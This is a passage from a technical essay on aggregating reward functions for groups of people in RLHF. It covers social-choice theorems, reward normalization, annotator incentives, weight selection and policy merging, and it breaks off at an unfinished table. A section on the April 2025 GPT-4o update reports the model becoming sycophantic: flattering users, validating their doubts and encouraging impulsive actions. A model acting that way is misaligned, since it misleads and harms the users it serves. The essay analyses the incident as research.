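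Under the third condition, a rule that ranks a against b can use only each group's scores for those two responses. Group 1's scores are 4 and 0, but since its scale is arbitrary, they could equally be 1 and 0, or 400 and 399. Group 2's scores of 0 and 1 could be 0 and 100. Only each group's preference between the two responses stays the same under every permitted change, so the rule can use no more information than the rules in Arrow's theorem.

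A developer can avoid Sen's result by assuming some comparability or giving up one of the conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some critics think it unreasonable to require all of Arrow's conditions. Harsanyi's theorem, which people often cite in support of weighted sums, does not supply a common unit, because changing a group's weight can offset any change in its scale.

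Approximate comparisons between people may also be possible. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that even very weak assumptions about such comparisons can rule out most of the options. In the example, c has the highest total for any multiplier between about 1.7 and 7.5. A developer who is confident that a point for group 2 is worth between two and seven points for group 1 can choose c without knowing the exact figure.

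### Common ways of rescaling rewards

Range scaling sets each group's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Alamdari and colleagues apply it to policies. If group *i* can expect a reward of *m*<sub>i</sub> from the policy that suits it worst and *M*<sub>i</sub> from the one that suits it best, its rescaled reward is

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i-m_i}{M_i-m_i}$$

Rescaling the rewards is only a convenience with voting rules that give the same result on any scale. If the developer adds the rescaled rewards instead, the developer assumes that the difference between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to every group. A group choosing between two acceptable writing styles then counts as much as one choosing between safe and dangerous medical advice.

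Range scaling also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. In the example, the rescaled scores for a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0.75 for group 1 and 0, 1 and 0.6 for group 2, so c wins with 1.35. If we add a response d that group 1 scores at 0 and group 2 at −9, group 2's other rescaled scores all fall between 0.9 and 1, and a wins with 1.9 against 1.71 for c. Group 2 loses influence over the choice between a and c because it strongly dislikes d, which violates Arrow's third condition.

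A z-score is a reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. Christiano and colleagues used this normalization. Applied to groups, it assumes that every group's preferences are equally strong overall. A single extreme response usually affects a z-score less than it affects a range, but the z-score still depends on which responses are included. The developer must also choose whether to calculate the mean and standard deviation over the whole dataset or separately for each prompt. If a group cares more about religion than about cooking, using the whole dataset preserves that difference, while normalizing each prompt separately removes it.

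Wang and colleagues propose a log-sigmoid transformation, which compares each response with a reference response to the same prompt:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference score removes the unknown constant for each prompt. Applying the logistic function σ turns the remaining difference into the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities across reward functions is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgments are independent given the response, the product is the probability that people prefer the response to every reference.

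The paper compares a response that beats each of two references 90 per cent of the time with one that beats them 45 and 99 per cent of the time. Adding the untransformed rewards gives a tie, because an excellent score on one property makes up for a poor score on the other. The transformed sum is higher for the balanced response, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45.

The researchers designed this for qualities, specifically helpfulness and harmlessness. Applied to groups, it assumes that the aim is a response acceptable to all of them, and that gains well above the reference hardly matter. It also still treats consistent choices as strong preferences. The choice of reference becomes important too, as the totals for the three-response example show:

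| Method | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range scaling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.35 | c |
| Z-scores | −0.32 | −0.24 | 0.55 | c |
| Log-sigmoid, reference is each group's middle score | −1.35 | −3.56 | −1.39 | a |
| Log-sigmoid, reference is each group's lowest score | −0.71 | −1.01 | −0.49 | c |

Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights, but they acknowledge that the references act much like weights. Lowering one reward's reference makes that reward easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other. In their RLHF experiment, a weighted sum worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, so they raised the helpfulness reference to match. The transformed sum was then better than the best weighted sum at producing responses that beat the starting model's typical response on both qualities.

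Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) is a recent method that applies z-scores during training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed it at NVIDIA as a modification of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. In both names, "group" means a set of responses to one prompt and has nothing to do with groups of people. GRPO generates several responses, adds up each one's rewards, and normalizes the totals to decide which responses to reinforce. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them:

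$$A_k^{(j)}=\frac{r_k^{(j)}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)},\qquad A^{(j)}=\sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

Here *r*<sub>k</sub><sup>(j)</sup> is the *k*-th reward for response *j*, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over all the responses to that prompt. *A*<sup>(j)</sup> is the advantage of response *j*, which determines how strongly training reinforces that response. A final step normalizes the advantages over the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

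Suppose the model has produced a, b and c once each. With equal weights, GRPO reinforces a most, while GDPO reinforces c most. If the two rewards belong to groups of people, using GDPO means assuming that both groups care equally about the differences among these responses. That assumption is least plausible when one group is almost indifferent. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalizing a nearly constant reward can turn random variations of 0.05 into advantages of about 1.4, as large as those from a real difference in quality.

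### Whether normalization changes training

Several studies from 2026 found that normalization affects the finished model, but nearly all of them combined rewards for different qualities.

Liu and colleagues trained small models to use external software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. On the model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent and formatted 80.7 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO, averaged over five runs. When they instead removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

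It is less clear whether GDPO helps on a slightly larger model. Liu and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent on a model with 3 billion parameters. He and colleagues tested the same kind of task on a later version of the benchmark and found that accuracy fell from 36.3 to 35.6 per cent at that size, though GDPO did better than GRPO at 1.5 billion. These differences are small, and He and colleagues averaged over repeated evaluations, which don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

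Similar evidence comes from other fields. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to convert symbolic music into programs, warns that a reward with high variance can dominate a sum regardless of the intended weights. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with one reward for following the prompt and another for visual appeal. Training on either reward alone lowered the other score, but combining them with GDPO raised the prompt-following score by 10.5 per cent and the visual-appeal score by 3.5 per cent.

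Weights may not work as intended even when the rewards are on equal scales. Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly within a length limit. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. The rate clearly rose on the hardest test only when the weight was reduced to 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since shortening an answer is much easier than solving the problem. Something similar might happen if one group wants a style that the model can already produce and another wants something harder to learn.

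One study does normalize by groups of people. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, worked at Apple on models that know something about the user. They compare each response's reward with the past rewards of the user's preference group:

$$\tilde A=\frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here μ<sub>p</sub> and σ<sub>p</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards that group *p* has received so far. If one group's rewards average 0.8 and another's average 0.3, a reward of 0.5 is below average for the first group and above average for the second. The researchers clustered users of a film-rating site and trained a model to predict which of four films each user would watch next. Their method reached 65.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.8 per cent for ordinary GRPO.

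This is evidence that group-specific scales can help a model learn from varied users. But the model could give each user a different answer, so the experiment didn't test what normalization does when groups want different things from a shared response. The reported accuracy also covers all users together, so it doesn't show whether smaller groups gained. How normalization affects groups that must share one policy is still mostly a theoretical question.

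### Incentives to exaggerate

If larger rewards bring more influence, people have a reason to exaggerate. In the three-response example, group 2 gets its least favourite response, a, when everyone answers honestly and the developer adds the rewards. If its members could make their rewards ten times as large, they would get their favourite, b. Group 1 could then exaggerate too.

Pairwise comparisons make it harder for annotators to exaggerate their preferences, because they cannot enter a number directly. They can still do so by choosing more consistently than they would if they answered honestly. Members of group 2 honestly choose b over a 73 per cent of the time. If they did so 98 per cent of the time, and exaggerated their other preferences by the same factor, their rewards would be four times as large. The sum would then select c, which they prefer to a.

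Rescaling changes the incentive to misreport scores but doesn't remove it. Range scaling cancels any exaggeration that multiplies all of a group's scores equally. But in the version with the fourth response, group 2 could understate its opposition to d by scoring it 0 instead of −9. This would restore the group's influence over the choice among the other responses and change the winner from a to c.

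Park and colleagues give an example in which annotators state probabilities instead of choosing between responses. One annotator's true probabilities for two answers are 0.6 and 0.4, while everyone else's are 0.2 and 0.8. The rule for combining their reports takes the lowest probability anyone assigns to each answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. If everyone reports honestly, the results are one-third and two-thirds. If the first annotator instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the results are 0.6 and 0.4, which match that annotator's true opinion.

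Their remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges people for the effect they have on others. The developer first chooses the collective opinion *p*\* that minimizes the total distance from everyone's reported opinions. Annotator *i* then pays

$$c_i=\sum_{j\ne i} d(P_j,p^*)\;-\;\min_{p}\sum_{j\ne i} d(P_j,p)$$

Here *P*<sub>j</sub> is annotator *j*'s report, and *d* measures the distance between opinions. The first sum is how far the annotators other than *i* are from the collective opinion. The second is how far they would have been if the developer had ignored *i*. The difference is the harm that *i*'s participation does to them.

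An annotator who cares about both the outcome and the charge wants to minimize their own distance from *p*\* plus everyone else's. The developer's rule already minimizes this total if the annotator reports honestly, so they cannot gain by lying.

In a simple case, three annotators have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the first answer. If distance is the squared difference between these probabilities, the collective opinion is the average of the reports. The table shows the result when the first annotator exaggerates and the others are honest.

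| First annotator's report | Collective opinion | Distance from true opinion | Charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.333 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 | 0.467 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

Without the charge, exaggerating would reduce the annotator's loss from 0.071 to 0.018. With it, honesty is better.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF projects impose no such charge. They suggest that a government could use taxes, or that a company could adjust what it pays annotators. The mechanism also assumes that everyone gives the same relative importance to the outcome and the charge. If the first annotator cared ten times as much about the outcome, they would lose 0.75 by being honest and only 0.32 by exaggerating, so they would again be better off exaggerating. Setting the right charges therefore requires knowing how much money the outcome is worth to each person,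 and a charge that deters a poor annotator may have little effect on a rich one.

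## How weights are chosen and what could justify them

Once the rewards are on a common scale, the developer has to decide how much each one counts. Published systems set these weights by convention, by hand, or by trying several values and keeping the best. Nearly all of them weight qualities of a response, such as safety or correctness. Explicit weights for groups of people are much rarer, and the reasons that justify weights for qualities often don't apply to groups.

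### How published systems weight qualities

Many recent systems score responses with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a second model marks one by one. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default is to add or average the marks. Developers who want unequal weights take them from the rubric's designers, from preference data, from correlations among the criteria, or from adjustments during training.

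The usual reason for equal weights is simplicity. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, gives each of nine counselling skills a weight of 1 to avoid extensive tuning. It leaves out two other skills because agreement on how to score them was low, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) offers evidence for equal weights. It compared several ratios for weighting non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness in a safety reward. Ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training unstable, while 1:1:1 scored best on two tests of resistance to harmful requests.

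Equal weights can still produce absurd rankings. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a wrong answer about the capital of France that outscores the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. When criteria overlap, a response also earns credit twice for the same property. The result therefore depends on how finely someone divided the checklist, just as equal weights for clusters of people depend on the number of clusters.

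Importance labels are meant to keep minor criteria from outweighing essential ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one. They then set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. They used unequal weights because they thought facts should matter more than style, but that doesn't determine the numbers. With these weights, four optional criteria together still outweigh an essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this problem compensation, because a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward from easier ones.

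Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by giving a judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single score. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle and hard to tune. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, found little difference between one fixed set of weights and weights that a judge model wrote for each task. Safety scores differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points across three models, slightly in favour of the fixed set.

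Small coefficients for secondary goals work well when one goal clearly comes first. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, gives 0.1 for the right format and 0.9 for a correct answer. It subtracts up to 0.1 for excessive length and adds 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language, since earlier versions had mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. A correct answer in the right format earns at least 0.9 even if it is too long and mixes languages, while a wrong answer earns at most 0.2. Changing each 0.1 to 0.05 would still leave correct answers ahead. Groups that disagree rarely agree on which goal comes first.

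Other coefficients are small because larger ones destabilize training. *TherapyGym* tested safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. Without a penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43, but the two larger penalties often made the total reward negative early in training and destabilized it. The researchers chose 0.1 because it worked, not necessarily because they thought a safety violation was only a tenth as important as a counselling skill.

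Weights can also reflect how much a developer trusts each measurement. *HomeGuard* (2026), which trains a model to spot hazards in household tasks, gives a weight of 1.0 to the basic safety verdict and 2.0 to naming the right type of hazard. It gives less weight to a measure of similarity in meaning because it is noisy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds criteria one at a time during training. The newest criterion gets half the total weight so that the model learns it quickly, and the older ones share the rest equally.

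Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, separate scale from importance more explicitly. They reward summaries for covering the right topics and for having the right length, with weights

$$w_r=\frac{f_r/\sigma_r}{\sum_k f_k/\sigma_k}$$

Here σ<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of reward *r*, estimated on about 5 per cent of the training data, and *f*<sub>r</sub> is an emphasis factor, set to 2 for topics and 1 for length. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for topics and 0.2 for length, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation equalizes the spread of the rewards, so the factor of 2 reflects the judgment that topics matter more. The researchers chose this factor based on performance on development data. When they added a reward for overlap with a reference summary, they gave it the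 same weight as the topic reward.

Such weights can differ even within one company. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models that NVIDIA trained to predict human ratings of five attributes. To combine the ratings into one score, NVIDIA chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. For a larger model trained on the same data, NVIDIA recommends different weights on its model page without giving a reason.

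| Attribute | Llama 3 70B reward model | Nemotron-4 340B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0 | −0.33 |

The difference in the helpfulness weights may matter less than it appears. Ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so shifting weight between them changes few rankings. The difference in the complexity weights may matter more, because complexity has a positive weight in the larger model's score and zero weight in the smaller model's.

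A developer who picks the weights that score best on a benchmark has a reason for them only if the benchmark's judgments are right. That is a fairly safe assumption when the benchmark marks a response as bad because it contains a mathematical error, but much less safe when two groups would disagree about which response is bad.

NVIDIA's next study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025), found that the weighted sum was unnecessary for this purpose. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. Using only the helpfulness rating leaves annotators to weigh the other qualities themselves, but it doesn't settle how to weigh annotators who disagree.

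### How developers weight people

An obvious choice is to weight each group by its share of the population. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*The Sign Estimator*, 2025) aim to maximize the population's average utility, so a group with 30 per cent of the people gets 30 per cent of the weight. They show that ordinary pooled training can miss this target even if the annotators are a perfectly representative sample.

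Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer response A to response B by 1 point, and 30 per cent prefer B by 4 points. On average A is worse by half a point, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. But A wins about 52 per cent of comparisons, because each choice counts once, however strong the preference behind it. The pooled reward therefore ranks A above B. More generally, Aouad and colleagues find that pooled training gives people whose choices are uncertain more influence than people whose choices are consistent.

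Their remedy trains the reward function to agree with the majority on as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, this recovers the ranking by average utility. In a test with simulated people, it reduced disagreement with the average from 12 to 8 per cent. It doesn't help in the example above, where preferences are lopsided and the majority chooses A.

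The target also depends on the assumption that different people's utilities are comparable. The model gives everyone's judgments the same amount of noise, which sets a shared unit, and fixes everyone's utility for one common option at zero, which sets a shared starting point. Park and colleagues similarly assume that all annotators' rewards have the same lower bound in their proof that merging rewards is equivalent to merging stated opinions.

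In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) weight both qualities and groups. They estimate how much each group cares about each quality from its members' judgments of which quality differs most between two responses. The more often members name a quality, the more weight it gets. The method does not estimate the weights on the groups, so someone has to supply them.

Developers can also weight people unintentionally when they clean their data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and discarded pairs where those three still differed too much. This is sensible if outliers are mistakes. But suppose five annotators judge each pair, and 20 per cent of all annotators belong to a group that answers −2 where everyone else answers 2. The group determines the result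 only when at least three of the five happen to be members, which happens for about 6 per cent of pairs. Filtering therefore reduces the group's influence from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent before anyone chooses a weight.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The relative weights of different rewards can change how a widely used product behaves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

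OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover matters such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. According to the post, the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the model's behaviour. The update discussed in the post added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

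A new signal can have this effect even if nobody changes the older signal's weight. Suppose the older signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and the new signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the older signal has a weight of 1, the flattering reply gets the higher total score when the new signal's weight exceeds 0.5.

OpenAI didn't publish its weights, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so readers can't tell from the post how much of the effect came from the new signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway.

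The OpenAI case concerned different signals of quality, and OpenAI doesn't describe a conflict between groups of users. But the arithmetic would be the same if a developer added a reward function for a new group. Every existing group would lose some influence, even if its own weight didn't change.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The examples so far suggest that weights are often improvised, but there is also a principled argument for using a weighted sum. It comes from the theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A policy is a lottery over responses. *Measure of Morality* (2025) and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) set out modern versions, which have three main conditions:

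- Each person's preferences over lotteries are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the axioms that guarantee this.
- The collective preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective preferences are indifferent too.

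The collective utility function *U* must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities *u*<sub>i</sub>, plus a constant:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i + c$$

The third condition means that the collective value of a lottery can depend only on how much utility it gives each person. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages both each person's expected utility and the collective value. The only functions that preserve averages in this way are weighted sums plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but that others later gave valid ones.

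The theorem allows negative weights unless the collective preferences also respect people's actual preferences. Positive weights follow from a stronger condition, which requires the collective preferences to rank one lottery above another whenever somebody finds it better and nobody finds it worse.

This is a strong defence of the weighted sum, because each condition is plausible and together they rule out every other form. A developer who multiplies the groups' expected rewards, for example, must sometimes violate the second condition. But the theorem does not determine the weights, since 99 and 1 satisfy its conditions as well as 50 and 50 do.

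The theorem also cannot justify equal weights unless the utilities already share a common scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about Zhou's later version of the theorem. Aouad and colleagues include a condition that society treats everyone symmetrically, which leads to an unweighted sum, but this too requires utilities that are already comparable.

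Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it, someone who didn't know which member of society they would become should consider each equally likely, and so would choose whatever maximizes average utility. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for protecting the worst-off. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that both arguments assume different people's utilities can be compared, and that critics have asked how anyone could know what all rational people would accept in such a position.

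RLHF may also fail to meet the theorem's conditions, one of which is that everyone agrees about the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose two groups both want advice that makes people healthier, but only one of them believes that a certain herbal remedy works. Their rewards differ because of a factual disagreement, but a weighted sum treats it as a difference in values. Annotators also usually compare definite responses, not lotteries, and Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities differ from Harsanyi's in this respect.

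*Consistent Aggregation* points out that, under Harsanyi's theorem, the same weights must apply in every situation. A developer who normalizes rewards separately for each prompt in effect changes the groups' weights from one prompt to the next, and so cannot use the theorem to justify the combined reward across all prompts.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a related result for reinforcement learning, where an agent may be unable to produce every lottery over outcomes. According to the paper, the original theorem can fail if there are infinitely many outcomes and only some lotteries are available. This matters less for a chatbot with a maximum response length, because it has finitely many possible responses and can in principle give them any probabilities.

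### Why every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum

Weighted sums can also be defended without Harsanyi's conditions. If policies can randomize, every Pareto-efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of the groups' expected rewards for some set of nonnegative weights. A developer who considers only weighted sums therefore doesn't exclude any efficient policy, however well or badly it treats the worst-off group.

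To see why, imagine a graph with one axis for each group. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the groups' expected rewards.

1. Take any two policies. A third policy can follow the first with some probability and the second the rest of the time, which gives each group the corresponding average of its two rewards. Every point on the straight line between two achievable points is therefore achievable, and the achievable region has no dents. Mathematicians call such a region convex.
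2. Choose a Pareto-efficient policy π\* and consider all the points that would be better than π\* for every group. This second region is also convex. It contains no achievable point, since otherwise π\* would not be efficient.
3. A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. With two groups the boundary is a straight line. Its equation is *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub> = *c*, where *u*<sub>i</sub> is group *i*'s expected reward and at least one *w*<sub>i</sub> is not zero. The weighted sum is at most *c* for every achievable point and at least *c* for every point in the better region.
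4. None of the weights can be negative. If one were, we could take a point in the better region and keep increasing that group's reward. The point would stay in the better region, but its weighted sum would eventually fall below *c*.
5. The better region comes arbitrarily close to π\*, so the weighted sum at π\* is at least *c*. But π\* is achievable, so the sum is also at most *c*. It therefore equals *c*, which is the highest value that any policy can achieve.

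The result still holds if every group's reward includes the same KL penalty. The penalty for a mixture of two policies is at most the average of their separate penalties, so mixing gives each group at least the average of its results under the two policies. The proof then uses the region of all points at or below the achievable ones.

Suppose response A gives group 1 a reward of 3 and group 2 a reward of 0, while response B gives group 1 a reward of 0 and group 2 a reward of 2. The policy that maximizes the worse-off group's expected reward chooses A 40 per cent of the time, which gives each group an expected reward of 1.2. Under a weighted sum with weights of 0.4 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2, A and B both score 1.2. Every mixture of A and B therefore maximizes the sum, including the 40 per cent policy, so the developer can't choose among them using the weights alone.

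The KL penalty breaks such ties because it gives each set of weights a single best policy. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, a weight of 0.319 on group 1 produces exactly the 40 per cent policy. If β is 0.1, the required weight is 0.392, and equal weights would give A more than 99 per cent of the time. The right weights exist, but a developer who guesses them in advance and is slightly off can get a very different policy.

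### Do weighted sums exclude fair policies?

*Projection Optimization* claims in its abstract, and again in the published version, that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one". The result above shows that this claim is too strong for the expected rewards that the paper's algorithm uses. If a policy does best for the worst-served objective, no other policy improves every objective at once, which is all that the proof requires. That policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum.

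The paper's own method relies on this connection. Xiong and Singh begin with a target for the expected rewards *z*<sub>i</sub>:

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i z_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}\ge c,\qquad p\le 1$$

The weights α<sub>i</sub> set how important each objective is, and *c* is the required score. With *p* = 1, the left side is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of *p* give more importance to objectives with low scores, and in the limit only the lowest score counts.

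In each round, the algorithm finds the point in the target region closest to the policy's current rewards. The direction from the current rewards to that point gives the weights for a weighted sum, and the algorithm finds the best policy for that sum. If harmlessness is furthest behind, its weight increases in the next round. The practical version runs for seven rounds and, in each one, uses the latest weights to merge policies trained on the individual rewards. Each merged policy is meant to be the best one for some weighted sum.

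Xiong and Singh compared this version with two existing methods that use the stated importance weights directly. With weights of 0.1 on harmlessness and 0.9 on helpfulness, their policy was 0.229 from the target, compared with 0.808 and 0.971 for the others. For harmlessness and humour, the differences between methods were often much smaller, and at one setting an existing method did slightly better. Because all three methods used weighted sums, the gains are evidence for adjusting the weights towards a stated goal.

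They also compared their method with max-min training, judging each by the lower of its two rewards. Their method scored higher on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but lower on harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146). The paper nevertheless describes the method as performing better overall.

A rule that scores each response separately by its lowest group reward can choose a response that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose A gives two groups rewards of 4 and 0, B gives them 0 and 4, and C gives them 1.5 each. The rule chooses C. If the weights sum to 1, C always has a weighted score of 1.5, while either A or B scores at least 2. Alternating between A and B gives both groups an average of 2, which is better than C, but each answer gives one of the groups 0. A developer who wants every answer to be tolerable to everyone has a good reason to prefer C, and needs something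 other than a weighted sum of these rewards to select it.

The claim is also correct in practice if the developer fixes the weights beforehand and never checks the resulting policy. That policy could neglect one group, even though other weights would have avoided this.

### Where a reason for the weights can come from

Comparison data cannot justify the weights between groups, because those weights don't appear in the loss that trains each group's reward function. The justification has to come from a view about why the annotators' judgments matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such views: annotators may be extending the designers' own judgments to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public.

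These views can support different weights for the same people. Suppose young people make up 80 per cent of the annotators but 40 per cent of the country's population. If the annotators only extend the designers' judgments, disagreement between age groups is noise, and Coyne sees little reason to weight the groups at all. If they provide evidence about what the public thinks, the developer should reduce the young annotators' total weight to 40 per cent. If the question is whether a medical answer is accurate, the developer has reason to give more weight to doctors of any age.

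If the annotators have authority as representatives, population shares are a natural starting point for the weights but may not be enough. Coyne argues that this view requires further moral argument about fairness and legitimacy. A small group that would lose every vote might have a claim to more weight than its population share, especially on questions that affect it most. Asking annotators how much weight each group deserves would provide useful information about their opinions, but the developer would still have to decide how to weight their answers.

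## What a fixed weighted sum does to groups that disagree

A developer who has scaled the groups' rewards and chosen weights can calculate what the trained policy should do when the groups disagree. Equal weights often don't give the groups equal influence. If the KL penalty is weak, a small change in the weights can determine which group gets its preferred response almost every time.

### The trained policy as a geometric mean

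If a developer trains a policy for group *k* alone, with reward *r*<sub>k</sub> and KL penalty β, the best policy is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that *e* to the power *r*<sub>k</sub>/β is proportional to π<sub>k</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>, which measures how much more likely a response is under the group's own policy than under the reference policy.

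Training on a weighted sum replaces *r*<sub>k</sub> in the exponent with Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>. Adding exponents is the same as multiplying powers, so the merged policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{w_k}=\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\sum_k w_k}\prod_k \pi_k^{\,w_k}$$

If the weights add up to one, the separate reference term disappears:

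$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}}{\sum_{y'}\prod_k \pi_k(y'\mid x)^{w_k}}$$

The merged policy is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the groups' own best policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. The reference policy still affects the result because it shapes each group's best policy.

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) proves this result and uses it to merge trained policies without further reinforcement learning. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) gives a similar derivation that also covers weights that don't sum to 1. Raising two groups' weights from one half to 1 each doubles the combined reward, which has the same effect as halving β.

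The formula is exact for whole responses, but only approximate when applied to each token (a word or part of a word) as a language model writes. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this approximation mainly on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, comparing merged policies with policies trained directly on the combined reward. Merging recovered most of the increase in reward, often with errors about as large as the difference between two training runs. This suggests that the formula is a reasonable guide to real training, at least for small models. But some training methods discard the scale of the combined reward, and the researchers sometimes had to strengthen the merged policy's changes to match the trained policy. The percentages below assume training that keeps the scale and reaches the exact optimum.

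### A worked conflict

Suppose group A prefers response X to response Y in 95 per cent of comparisons, and group B prefers Y to X in 70 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward for X is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 higher than its reward for Y, and B's reward for Y is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 higher than its reward for X. Suppose also that the reference policy makes X and Y equally likely.

With β = 1, a policy trained only for A would choose X 95 per cent of the time, and one trained only for B would choose it 30 per cent of the time. With equal weights, X leads by (2.94 − 0.85)/2 = 1.05 points, so the merged policy chooses it 74 per cent of the time. The geometric mean gives the same answer:

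$$\frac{\sqrt{0.95\times 0.30}}{\sqrt{0.95\times 0.30}+\sqrt{0.05\times 0.70}}=\frac{0.534}{0.534+0.187}=0.74$$

With β = 0.1, the same lead has ten times the effect, and X gets more than 99.9 per cent.

The table shows how often X appears under different weights. The last column shows an alternative that Halpern and colleagues mention, in which the system keeps several policies and picks one at random for each response. Here each group has its own policy, and the system picks it with a probability equal to the group's weight.

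| Weight on A | Weighted sum, β = 1 | Weighted sum, β = 0.1 | Random choice of policy, β = 0.1 |
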